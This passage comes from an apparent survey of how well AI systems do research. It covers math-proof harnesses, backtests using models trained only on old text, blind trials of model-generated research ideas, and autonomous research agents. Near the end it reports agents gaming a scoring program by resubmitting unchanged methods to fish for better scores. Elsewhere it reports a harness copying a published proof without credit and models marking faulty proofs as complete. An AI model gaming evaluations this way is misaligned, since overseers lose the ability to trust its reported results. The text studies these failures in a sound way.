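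The comparison also involves models other than Astra. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models inside ProofCouncil: Astra, the more powerful Astra Pro, two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gain may have come from the other models' knowledge, or from their catching mistakes that Astra tends to overlook.

Another harness, MerLean, used Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol and solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. The open-weight system, Humanize, cost about $2,000 and solved none. A harness can therefore make a model perform worse, for instance by splitting a problem badly or discarding a correct proof. A poor score from one harness isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

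Better models also did much of what harnesses had done before. In October, Astra alone solved about as many problems as ProofCouncil had in June, at around a hundredth of the cost. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough.

### Equal budgets

ProofCouncil spent 52 times as much as Astra alone in October, so its lead could come from its design or just from its budget. The same money would have bought 52 attempts by Astra at every problem. If Astra had a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, then the chance that at least one of 52 attempts succeeded would be

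1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Someone would still have to find the correct proof among 52 confident ones. A fair control would therefore give the plain model the same budget as ProofCouncil and a simple program that asks the model to compare its own proofs and submit the best. First Proof didn't run this control, so ProofCouncil's results show that its design and budget together can help, but not how much each contributed. UCLA's June result suggests that money alone is not enough.

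How the budget is divided among problems also matters, and an average cost per problem doesn't show this. In June, ProofCouncil solved problems 1, 7 and 9 for less than $50 each, but about 60% of its total spending went on problems 4, 8 and 10, which it failed to solve. On the easier problems, the harness raised the cost but did little to improve the results.

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of Ansatz, a newer harness from UCLA, to find out which ones matter on the June problems. Ansatz has several copies of a model work on a problem in parallel, stores the results they prove, and sends each result to a separate copy for checking. The full version passed all ten problems by the researchers' own criterion, although one of its answers was only partial.

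| Version of Ansatz | Passed, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 10 |
| Plain notebook instead of linked facts | 8 |
| No map of plans and dead ends | 7 |
| Copies check their own work | 6 |
| No separate advice on strategy | 6 |

The copies were very poor at checking their own work. They rejected only 3 of 831 results, while a separate checker rejected 20 of the 206 accepted results it reviewed. Armstrong and colleagues had the same problem in February, when models kept marking faulty proofs as complete.

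These scores aren't comparable with First Proof's because models did the grading instead of experts. The organisers had also published the human solutions on 10 June, and several of Ansatz's developers had worked on UCLA's June entry, so they could have known the problems when they built Ansatz. The differences between versions are more informative than the score of ten, but each difference is only a few problems.

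Better tooling can improve a model's results without more spending. An example from outside research is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The first harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The second preserved its internal reasoning between steps and compressed long conversations. The second was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra could already play the games, but it did much worse when it had to rely on its notes.

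### When a harness beats an expert

Better tooling can also help a model more than expert guidance does. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a search for an algebraic proof of the Miyaoka–Mori criterion, a result in geometry. Three mathematicians, Du, Guo and Xie, first used GPT-6 Astra Pro in its ordinary web interface, but it found no solution even after they gave it many rounds of mathematical guidance. A harness called Pharos, running on Astra, then found a proof in just under 20 hours without human intervention.

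Pharos has copies of the model spend an hour or two on each intermediate fact and keeps the facts that pass a check. It accumulated 273 facts, of which only four appear in the final proof. Much of this work was wasted, but in a single conversation the model would have had to find the right four without losing track of the rest.

When experts gave Pharos hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about eight hours faster than without them. That difference could partly be luck, because only one run of each kind was reported, on one problem. But one correct proof without hints is enough to show that the model didn't need them. Anyone who had seen only the failed conversations might have concluded that Astra lacked the ability, or that the experts had given it the wrong ideas.

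### Why the measured gap is usually too small

The plain runs in First Proof were already well above default performance. For the June test, OpenAI supplied a prompt that told ChatGPT to "work very hard" and not to stop without a complete proof, and the organisers used ChatGPT's highest reasoning setting. In October, they set Astra to maximum effort. A higher effort setting alone can make a large difference, as it did for Opus in *SciResearch-Eval*. The difference between the plain and harness scores therefore excludes any gains from the prompt and extra reasoning.

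The organisers' preliminary checks give some idea of how much difference this could make. In April, problem authors tried the ordinary GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 on the candidate problems, with a limit of 30 minutes. These models solved none of the ten problems used in the June test, but GPT-5.5 Pro solved five. They scored zero partly because the organisers wanted problems that models couldn't solve by standard methods and had discarded two candidates after these checks.

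The best unaided performance found so far could also rise with more spending. In August, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other problems without success. He added, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that it hadn't spent much on each problem and could push computation "much further". Brown works for the company that sells the model, but any result obtained on a fixed budget could improve with a larger one.

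A measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the true gap, unless something inflates the measurement. This can happen if the harness calls a stronger model, if its designers built ideas about the problems into it, or if it scored well by chance on a small set of problems.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

Reports of AI systems solving open problems rarely include the number of problems the systems failed to solve. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that without the full list of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or an average cost. Testing every model on a fixed list of problems with the same budget makes both calculations possible.

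*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open math problems. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the test needs no referees. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

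One model's run costs at most $20,400 (68 × $300). Equal spending does not mean equal computation, since companies set their own prices, but it does let a mathematician with a grant compare what each model can do for the same money.

The low score depends partly on the budget and the single attempt. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026), which runs the test. That count includes solutions found without AI, so it doesn't measure what models could do at their best. But it shows that a problem a model failed to solve for $300 could still be solved soon afterward.

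The difference between the 3% on the Erdős problems and Astra's seven out of ten on First Proof may have several causes. Mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems. The Erdős problems are probably also much harder, since many people had tried them, and a proof in Lean takes additional work. To separate these effects, researchers could give models solved but unpublished problems and tell only some of the models that a short proof exists.

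### How human ideas get into a harness

The people who write a harness's instructions can include ideas about the test. For example, a designer who has seen the problems can put a trick that solves all of them in the general instructions. METR's rule offers limited protection against this, since even the strategy hint in *SciResearch-Eval* would count as elicitation under it.

First Proof guards against this by keeping the problems secret until the test and publishing each harness's code afterwards. The ETH team tuned its system, ProofCouncil, on about 30 other problems that mathematicians had sent in. The team probably learned which instructions work well in research mathematics, but it couldn't have given ProofCouncil the key idea for a problem nobody on the team had seen.

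Memory is harder to control, because Ansatz can search facts, dead ends and lessons from its earlier projects. If an expert steered one of those projects, a result found with the expert's help could turn up in a later run that seems unaided. Ansatz has a setting that turns this access off. A clean test should either use that setting or include the earlier projects in the record of human help.

Ideas can also come from the published literature. Problem 2 in the June batch was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had solved in a 2025 paper. Three systems passed it, all by adapting his proof, and in places ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line without citing it. Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. The systems were unaided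 in that nobody gave them a hint, and they did useful work in recognising that the old proof applied and translating it to a different kind of map, but the central idea was Schwartz's.

### People chose every problem

All these tests start after a person has decided what to prove. In First Proof, people also knew the problem had a solution a few pages long. Knowing this is valuable to a researcher, who usually has to decide whether to keep trying, change the question or give up.

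The wording of a problem can also reveal part of the answer. Problem 2 asked for a proof that a particular limit is √3, so the systems didn't have to find the number. Problem 1 didn't state the answer, and Momus spent its attempt trying to prove a wrong answer. It made the same mistake on problem 8.

The human contribution to problem 7 was mostly in posing the question. Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, who set it, wrote that the novelty was in defining a new mathematical object, and that its properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. He and his colleagues had needed only a few hours. All four systems passed problem 7, and it was the only problem that Momus solved.

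Even the news that a problem is solvable may help. Thezvi noted that after OpenAI announced its ten results, people got two other models to prove one of them in ordinary chat interfaces. Those models may already have been able to do it, but the announcement gave users a good reason to choose that problem and keep trying.

Abouzaid and colleagues accept that finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions is at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (late 2026) gives a small example of the difference between finding a statement and proving it. Its author had found a lower bound for a certain quantity without AI, and that bound was essential for working out what the paper's later theorem should say. Astra then helped to prove the theorem. When the author asked Astra for lower bounds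 on the same quantity, it didn't find this one, though it could prove the bound once it had the statement.

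## Can a model reach a known discovery from what was known before it?

A program can check a proof at once, but it may take years to find out whether a new idea in biology or physics is right. A backtest avoids the wait by using a known discovery. Researchers choose a cutoff date, give a model only material from before it, and see whether the model reaches a finding that came later. The term comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices before risking money on it.

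Backtests can differ in how much they require of the model. In an easy backtest of Swanson's fish-oil discovery, the model would be given two possible results of the clinical trial and have to pick the one that occurred. In a harder version, it would be given the articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome and have to work out what they imply together. In the hardest, it would be given the medical literature up to 1985 and have to find both the articles and the question.

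These versions differ enormously in how much help they give. A library of 191,000 papers contains about 18 billion possible pairs. Picking out the right pair provides about 34 bits of information if every pair was equally likely beforehand, and still a lot if the absurd pairs are excluded. A model that succeeds after being given the two papers has therefore skipped most of the search.

### Picking the true result

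BrainBench, which *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced, is a test of the easy kind. Each item consists of two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. The models didn't have to write an answer. The researchers computed how surprising each model found each version, using a measure called perplexity:

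perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i after reading the earlier ones. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173. This means the model gave each piece of text a typical probability of 69% in the real abstract and 46% in the altered one.

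The models outperformed the neuroscientists, and one with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. Like the experts, the models were right more often when they were confident. So even the models of 2024 had learned a good deal about how experiments tend to turn out. Picking the right outcome need not involve following an argument, however. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, perhaps because they could still learn which brain regions and effects occur together. People had also designed every experiment and written down both outcomes, so the model only chose between the two, which supplies at most one bit per item.

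### Combining papers that someone else chose

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, asked models to produce the finding themselves. They collected 17,839 papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each paper, one of Google's Gemini models named two earlier papers whose ideas it combined, and summarised them. Another wrote the paper's central insight without mentioning the paper. The model being tested reads the two summaries and proposes an insight, which Gemini 3 Pro scores from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. To check this grader, two doctoral students also scored 60 proposals. Their average scores put the proposals in a similar order to Gemini's, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

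Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which under the scoring guide means it usually got the topic right but missed the main contribution. The far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well.

He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning. For each pair of papers, it wrote eight proposals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which would put its score at roughly 6.4. Its advantage was 34% on pairs in which neither paper had appeared in its training. Training the model to copy real insights helped only a little.

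The training used only papers about language processing, yet GIANTS-4B also improved in the other fields, so the training can't have worked by supplying facts about physics or economics. It may have brought out a general ability to combine ideas. It may also have taught the model how the answer key is phrased, since Gemini models wrote the key and graded both the training and the main test. Two results suggest that the improvement wasn't only in phrasing. Human raters found GIANTS-4B's proposals closer to the real insights than the untrained model's. And a separate model, trained to predict which abstracts will be cited more, picked GIANTS-4B's proposals 68% of the time without needing the real insight for comparison.

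The test papers date from after July 2023, later than any paper in the extra training. But Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its original training text could include many of them. This overlap wouldn't explain the improvement, because both versions of the model started from the same text. It does make the low scores of the models without the extra training look worse, since some of the answers may have been in their original training text.

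### Finding the papers

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a research question and a shortlist of 75 papers that included those behind the real study. GPT-4o kept 45.7% of the true inspirations when it could choose only three papers, compared with 4% for guessing, and 83.4% when it could choose 15. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that models are good at finding unexpected associations, but real researchers have no such shortlist.

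Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, removed the shortlist. They asked 184 researchers about 207 of their own computer science papers from 2025 and 2026. The researchers checked or rewrote a description of each project's question as it stood before the main findings, and marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. Some of the 894 resulting questions are about the project's central problem, while others approach it from a single subfield. A system gets one question and searches a library of 190,896 papers, limited to those from before the project. These are the shares of the credited papers that appeared among its top 20:

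| System | Central question | Subfield question |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 23% | 26% |
| Search by meaning (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 with a search tool | 37% | 43% |
| o3 as a research agent | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 as a research agent | 53% | 50% |

A random choice of 20 papers would contain about 0.01% of them, so even keyword search is over 2,000 times better than chance. Fable's training text runs to June 2026 and may include the finished papers, which could have inflated its result.

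Search by meaning returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This finds the right topic but doesn't pick out the useful papers within it, because the papers the authors rejected were at least as similar to the question as those they credited. Agents can work only with what their search tools return, and GPT-4.1's searches returned just 46% of the credited papers. When Kim and colleagues added the missing papers to the results, the models ranked more credited papers near the top, and the stronger models gained most. Having GPT-4.1 reword the question didn't reliably help, and letting it read beyond the abstracts made little difference. The models were better at recognising useful papers than at finding them, which is consistent with their having knowledge that they don't use when searching.

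The results probably overstate Qwen3-Embedding-8B's performance, because Kim and colleagues used it, along with keyword search, to find papers that the authors hadn't cited but might still credit. Such papers make up 43.6% of those credited for the subfield questions. A useful uncited paper that both searches missed would never have reached the authors.

Even this test gives the model the question, and none of these studies asked a model to find both a worthwhile question and the papers needed to answer it from the literature alone.

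### Models that have read nothing modern

Older discoveries make poor tests because every modern model was trained on text that contains the answer. Telling a model to behave as if it hadn't been doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompts make leading models write convincingly as people of the past. Up to 20% of responses contained giveaways, such as a remark that the model was not familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on old text made the writing more authentic, but readers could still tell the difference. Only training a model from scratch on old text can rule out later knowledge, provided the text really is old.

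Several such models existed by late 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared their own, TypewriterLM, with four others and two ordinary models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with a guessing rate of about 25%:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 34% |
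| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL (ordinary) | to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B (ordinary) | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

Other models trained only on text from before a cutoff include *GPT-1905*, which is the same size as GPT-1900 but also covers the years just before Einstein's first paper on relativity. Ranke-4B comes in versions that stop at different years between 1913 and 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Economists have trained a series of models, one for each cutoff year from 1999 to 2024, to test financial forecasts. Researchers could backtest the 2011 model on the use of CRISPR to edit genes, Wolf's example of a breakthrough, which Doudna and Charpentier published in 2012.

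These models are weak by modern standards. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but scores only slightly higher. Its developers also trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text, and it scored higher than talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 eliminated only about half of the difference. Scanning errors may account for some of the rest. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Modern models outperform talkie even on questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), talkie scored 20–23%, compared with 98% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

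The best sign that such a model can go beyond its training text comes from programming. Talkie's training text dates from before 1931, so it contains no Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few example programs in Python and asked it to write new ones. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes text by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that decodes it with one very small change, replacing a plus sign with a minus.

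### Could one of them discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it would find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein presented in 1915 (Zhang Jiaxin, *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 2026). Hassabis regards it as a test of general AI. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed applying the same idea to other breakthroughs.

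The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, the project behind GPT-1900. Its developer, Michael Hla, gave GPT-1900 descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a passenger can't tell acceleration from gravity. The model failed in most cases, and Zhang reports that it mainly imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

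Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind had predicted a different kind of failure in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), arguing that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not have formed the premises. Einstein had too little data to generalise from, so he had to propose an explanation and then see what followed. Hla's model got one of the most important premises from the lift and still failed. That suggests it was too weak even to work out the consequences, so its failure doesn't support Zahavy's claim about stronger models.

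A 1911 cutoff would also give the model a lot of help, because Einstein had already done part of the conceptual work. He had published special relativity and the principle that the lift illustrates, but in German, like many of the physicists he was responding to. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly or entirely on English, so a model like them could fail just because its training data lacked the papers it was supposed to build on.

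Success would be hard to trust because later text leaks into the training data. An early version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the final version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when libraries misdate books, editors add introductions to old ones, or modern transcription software inserts modern facts. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version of GPT-1900, the standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900.

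Post-training can also leak modern knowledge into a model. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to converse with it, and after this training an early version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a source passage written before 1913, plus common words like "the".

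To check for leaks, both teams measured the probability their models assigned to descriptions of historical events. It should fall for events after the cutoff, and it did, whereas it stayed fairly flat for a modern Llama model. But an average over thousands of events won't reveal a single misdated textbook, and one page on general relativity could be enough to invalidate Hassabis's test. Anyone who claimed a success would have to search the training text for such a page. Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM's training text, so outsiders could search it.

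The shortage of old text may be the harder obstacle. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion words and word pieces of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but the amount from before 1911 must be smaller. Unless developers find ways for models to learn much more from the same text, a model that passes the leakage checks will be far weaker than the models people want to evaluate.

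Simulated worlds avoid the shortage because researchers can generate as much data from them as they like. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model data from invented planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law for each system. However, a simulation lacks the many irrelevant facts and theories that a real physicist has to sort through.

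### Giveaway questions and narrow grading

A model that has never seen a discovery can still get the answer from the wording of the question. Kim and colleagues reworded 130 of their 894 questions because a phrase gave away the solution or treated the project as finished. To measure how much a large giveaway would help, they gave a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent the finished paper's title and abstract. Its share of credited papers rose from 39% to 50% on the central questions, but only from 47% to 49% on the subfield questions.

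In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model couldn't identify them by name. This makes recall harder, but a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it. As with hints, whoever writes the puzzle also already knows the answer.

Even a carefully worded question reveals that the problem led to a result, as in First Proof. A good control would mix in questions from failed projects and pairs of papers that nobody has usefully combined.

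Grading is a separate problem because two papers can inspire many good ideas. When several later papers in GIANTS built on the same pair, He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the most cited one as the right answer. A model that proposed the idea in one of the other papers would get a low score, even though researchers had published that idea. Comparing each proposal with all the later papers and keeping the best match would fix this, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem that a good idea may not have been published.

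Kim and colleagues came closer to a solution by letting authors credit papers they had not cited or even known about. These judgements are still opinions formed in hindsight. In a small check on one paper, coauthors matched only 43–60% of the first author's choices, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

| Design | Later text | Giveaway wording | Grading by resemblance | Good ideas nobody published |
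|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Partly guarded, by recent abstracts | Not guarded; the answer is one of two options | Guarded; the real result decides | Doesn't arise |
| He-Yueya and colleagues | Guarded only in the extra training | Not guarded; the right pair is given | Partly guarded, by a separate citation predictor | Mostly not guarded |
| Kim and colleagues | Guarded by older models, a dated library and no web access | Guarded by hand review, but the question is given | Guarded; authors judge usefulness | Partly guarded, by crediting uncited papers |
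| Models trained on old text | Guarded, apart from leaks | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader |

An idea that researchers did not take up can get full credit only if it is judged directly, through an experiment or a blind expert review.

Strict dating also limits which models can be tested. To be sure that their main models hadn't been trained on the finished papers, Kim and colleagues had to use GPT-4.1 and o3, whose training text ends in June 2024. By October 2026, both were well behind the best models. Testing Fable 5.1 with the same certainty would require papers from after June 2026, and few existed yet. Kim and colleagues therefore built software that drafts test questions from any newly published paper, for the paper's authors to correct.

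## How good are the research ideas that models choose themselves?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large blind trial comparing a model's research ideas with people's. The trial involved 104 researchers in language processing and had experts judge unpublished ideas directly. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but later studies reused the trial's ideas and software.

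### A blind trial

Si and colleagues had 49 researchers each write one idea for a project on prompting, which means getting better results from a model by changing its instructions. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as coding and factual accuracy. Si and colleagues paired each idea with one from the model on the same topic, so that neither side could gain by picking a more exciting subject. All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell whether a rewritten idea came from a person or the model were right half the time, no better than guessing.

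The model worked in a harness that searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and had the model compare the rest in pairs to find the best. Si also picked a second set of the model's ideas by hand. Then 79 reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10:

| Average score | People's ideas | Model's ideas, picked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
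|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's advantage in novelty held up whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its lower feasibility score could easily be due to chance. Overall, the model's ideas were clearly better than people's only when Si had picked them, and even then not in every analysis. Si and the model agreed on 17 of the 49 picks. The extra half point in the last column reflects a person's judgement, so it doesn't count towards the model's unaided performance.

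The trial doesn't show that the model's ideas were better than experts' best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

The model also repeated itself so often that only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, so generating more would have added little. The similarity cut-off of 0.8 for duplicates may have merged some ideas that were different. Still, the repetition fits the loss of diversity that many researchers attribute to post-training.

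### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where each idea came from.

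| Average score | People's ideas, before | After | Model's ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of people's ideas on all four measures. People's ideas had higher final scores on each measure, but there were only 19 of them and 24 from the model, so those differences could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared, but only weakly supports the conclusion that people's ideas were better.

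Six of the model's proposals involved hiring people to rate outputs, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic ratings instead, which accounts for part of the drop, but leaving out those six projects didn't change the result. A bigger reason seems to be that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the papers saw that it didn't help much, needed too much computation or hadn't been compared with strong alternatives.

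How the harness chose ideas may have added to the drop. It picked the winners of a contest between written proposals, which favours ideas that sound better than they are, whereas people's ideas did not go through such a contest.

### How many of the ideas were new?

The novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by a point even though the methods had stayed the same. Perhaps the first reviewers hadn't recognised where some of the ideas came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-written research was copied and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' software, 4 were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and 10 were papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

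Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed substantial borrowing in 12 documents, or 24%. Seven of these matched an earlier method step by step, and five took much of their method from two or three papers. The share was 36% including cases in which the researchers could not be reached. One published example proposed a way to measure a model's confidence using a "resonance graph", which an earlier paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix.

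The harness's check for copying removed only about 1% of proposals. In a separate test on deliberately copied proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when given the source, but only 51% when it had to search for it.

Nobody searched for the sources of people's ideas with the same suspicion, so the study can't show that models borrow more than people do. The 24% also includes both step-by-step copies and ideas that take parts from two or three papers. Combining parts this way can be legitimate research if the combination is new and the sources get credit, as when Swanson combined two literatures. The 14% that were direct copies are therefore the clearer evidence. They show that the model could match a known method to a topic, which is a kind of retrieval, but not that it could invent a method.

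### Agents that do the whole study

An agent is a model run in software that lets it act over many steps. By 2026, agents could carry out studies themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had an author of each paper grade the result like a conference submission. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data was built to handle.

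Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

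The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble began when the agents had to decide what would count as a fair test. They tried their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the hypotheses when the results were poor. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

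The agents also handled criticism badly. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model for review, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised, mixed with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

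So the model could state the main objections but didn't act on them, which suggests that some of the failure is part of the elicitation gap. However, the reviewer's constant rejections don't prove good judgement, since it might have rejected a strong paper too. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

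Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, which sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. This agent found a real dataset to test on, but it used its whole budget in just over two days without making a new contribution. Telling agents to explore for longer hadn't worked either. A better harness might still help, for example by making the agent restart from a rejected hypothesis with a stronger test.

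Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a model had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The two papers were clearly rejected and probably would not have been accepted without these limitations, but the limitations make it harder to generalize the result to other kinds of research.

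### When every idea gets a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task with a measurable goal. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training.

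Five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model with it, and sent the model to a separate program for testing. All five could see one another's results and build on the best. They weren't allowed to train on the tests or copy the answers of a stronger model. For each test, the program calculated

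share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and combined the tests with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three tests would get 17%, compared with 34% for an ordinary average. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Scores rose on all ten failures. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, so the gains extended beyond the tests they were working towards.

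For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't direct, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards.

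That bias can be large. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, the best score would be about one standard deviation too high. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. The human ideas were also a weak baseline on three of the seven failures, where none of them both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

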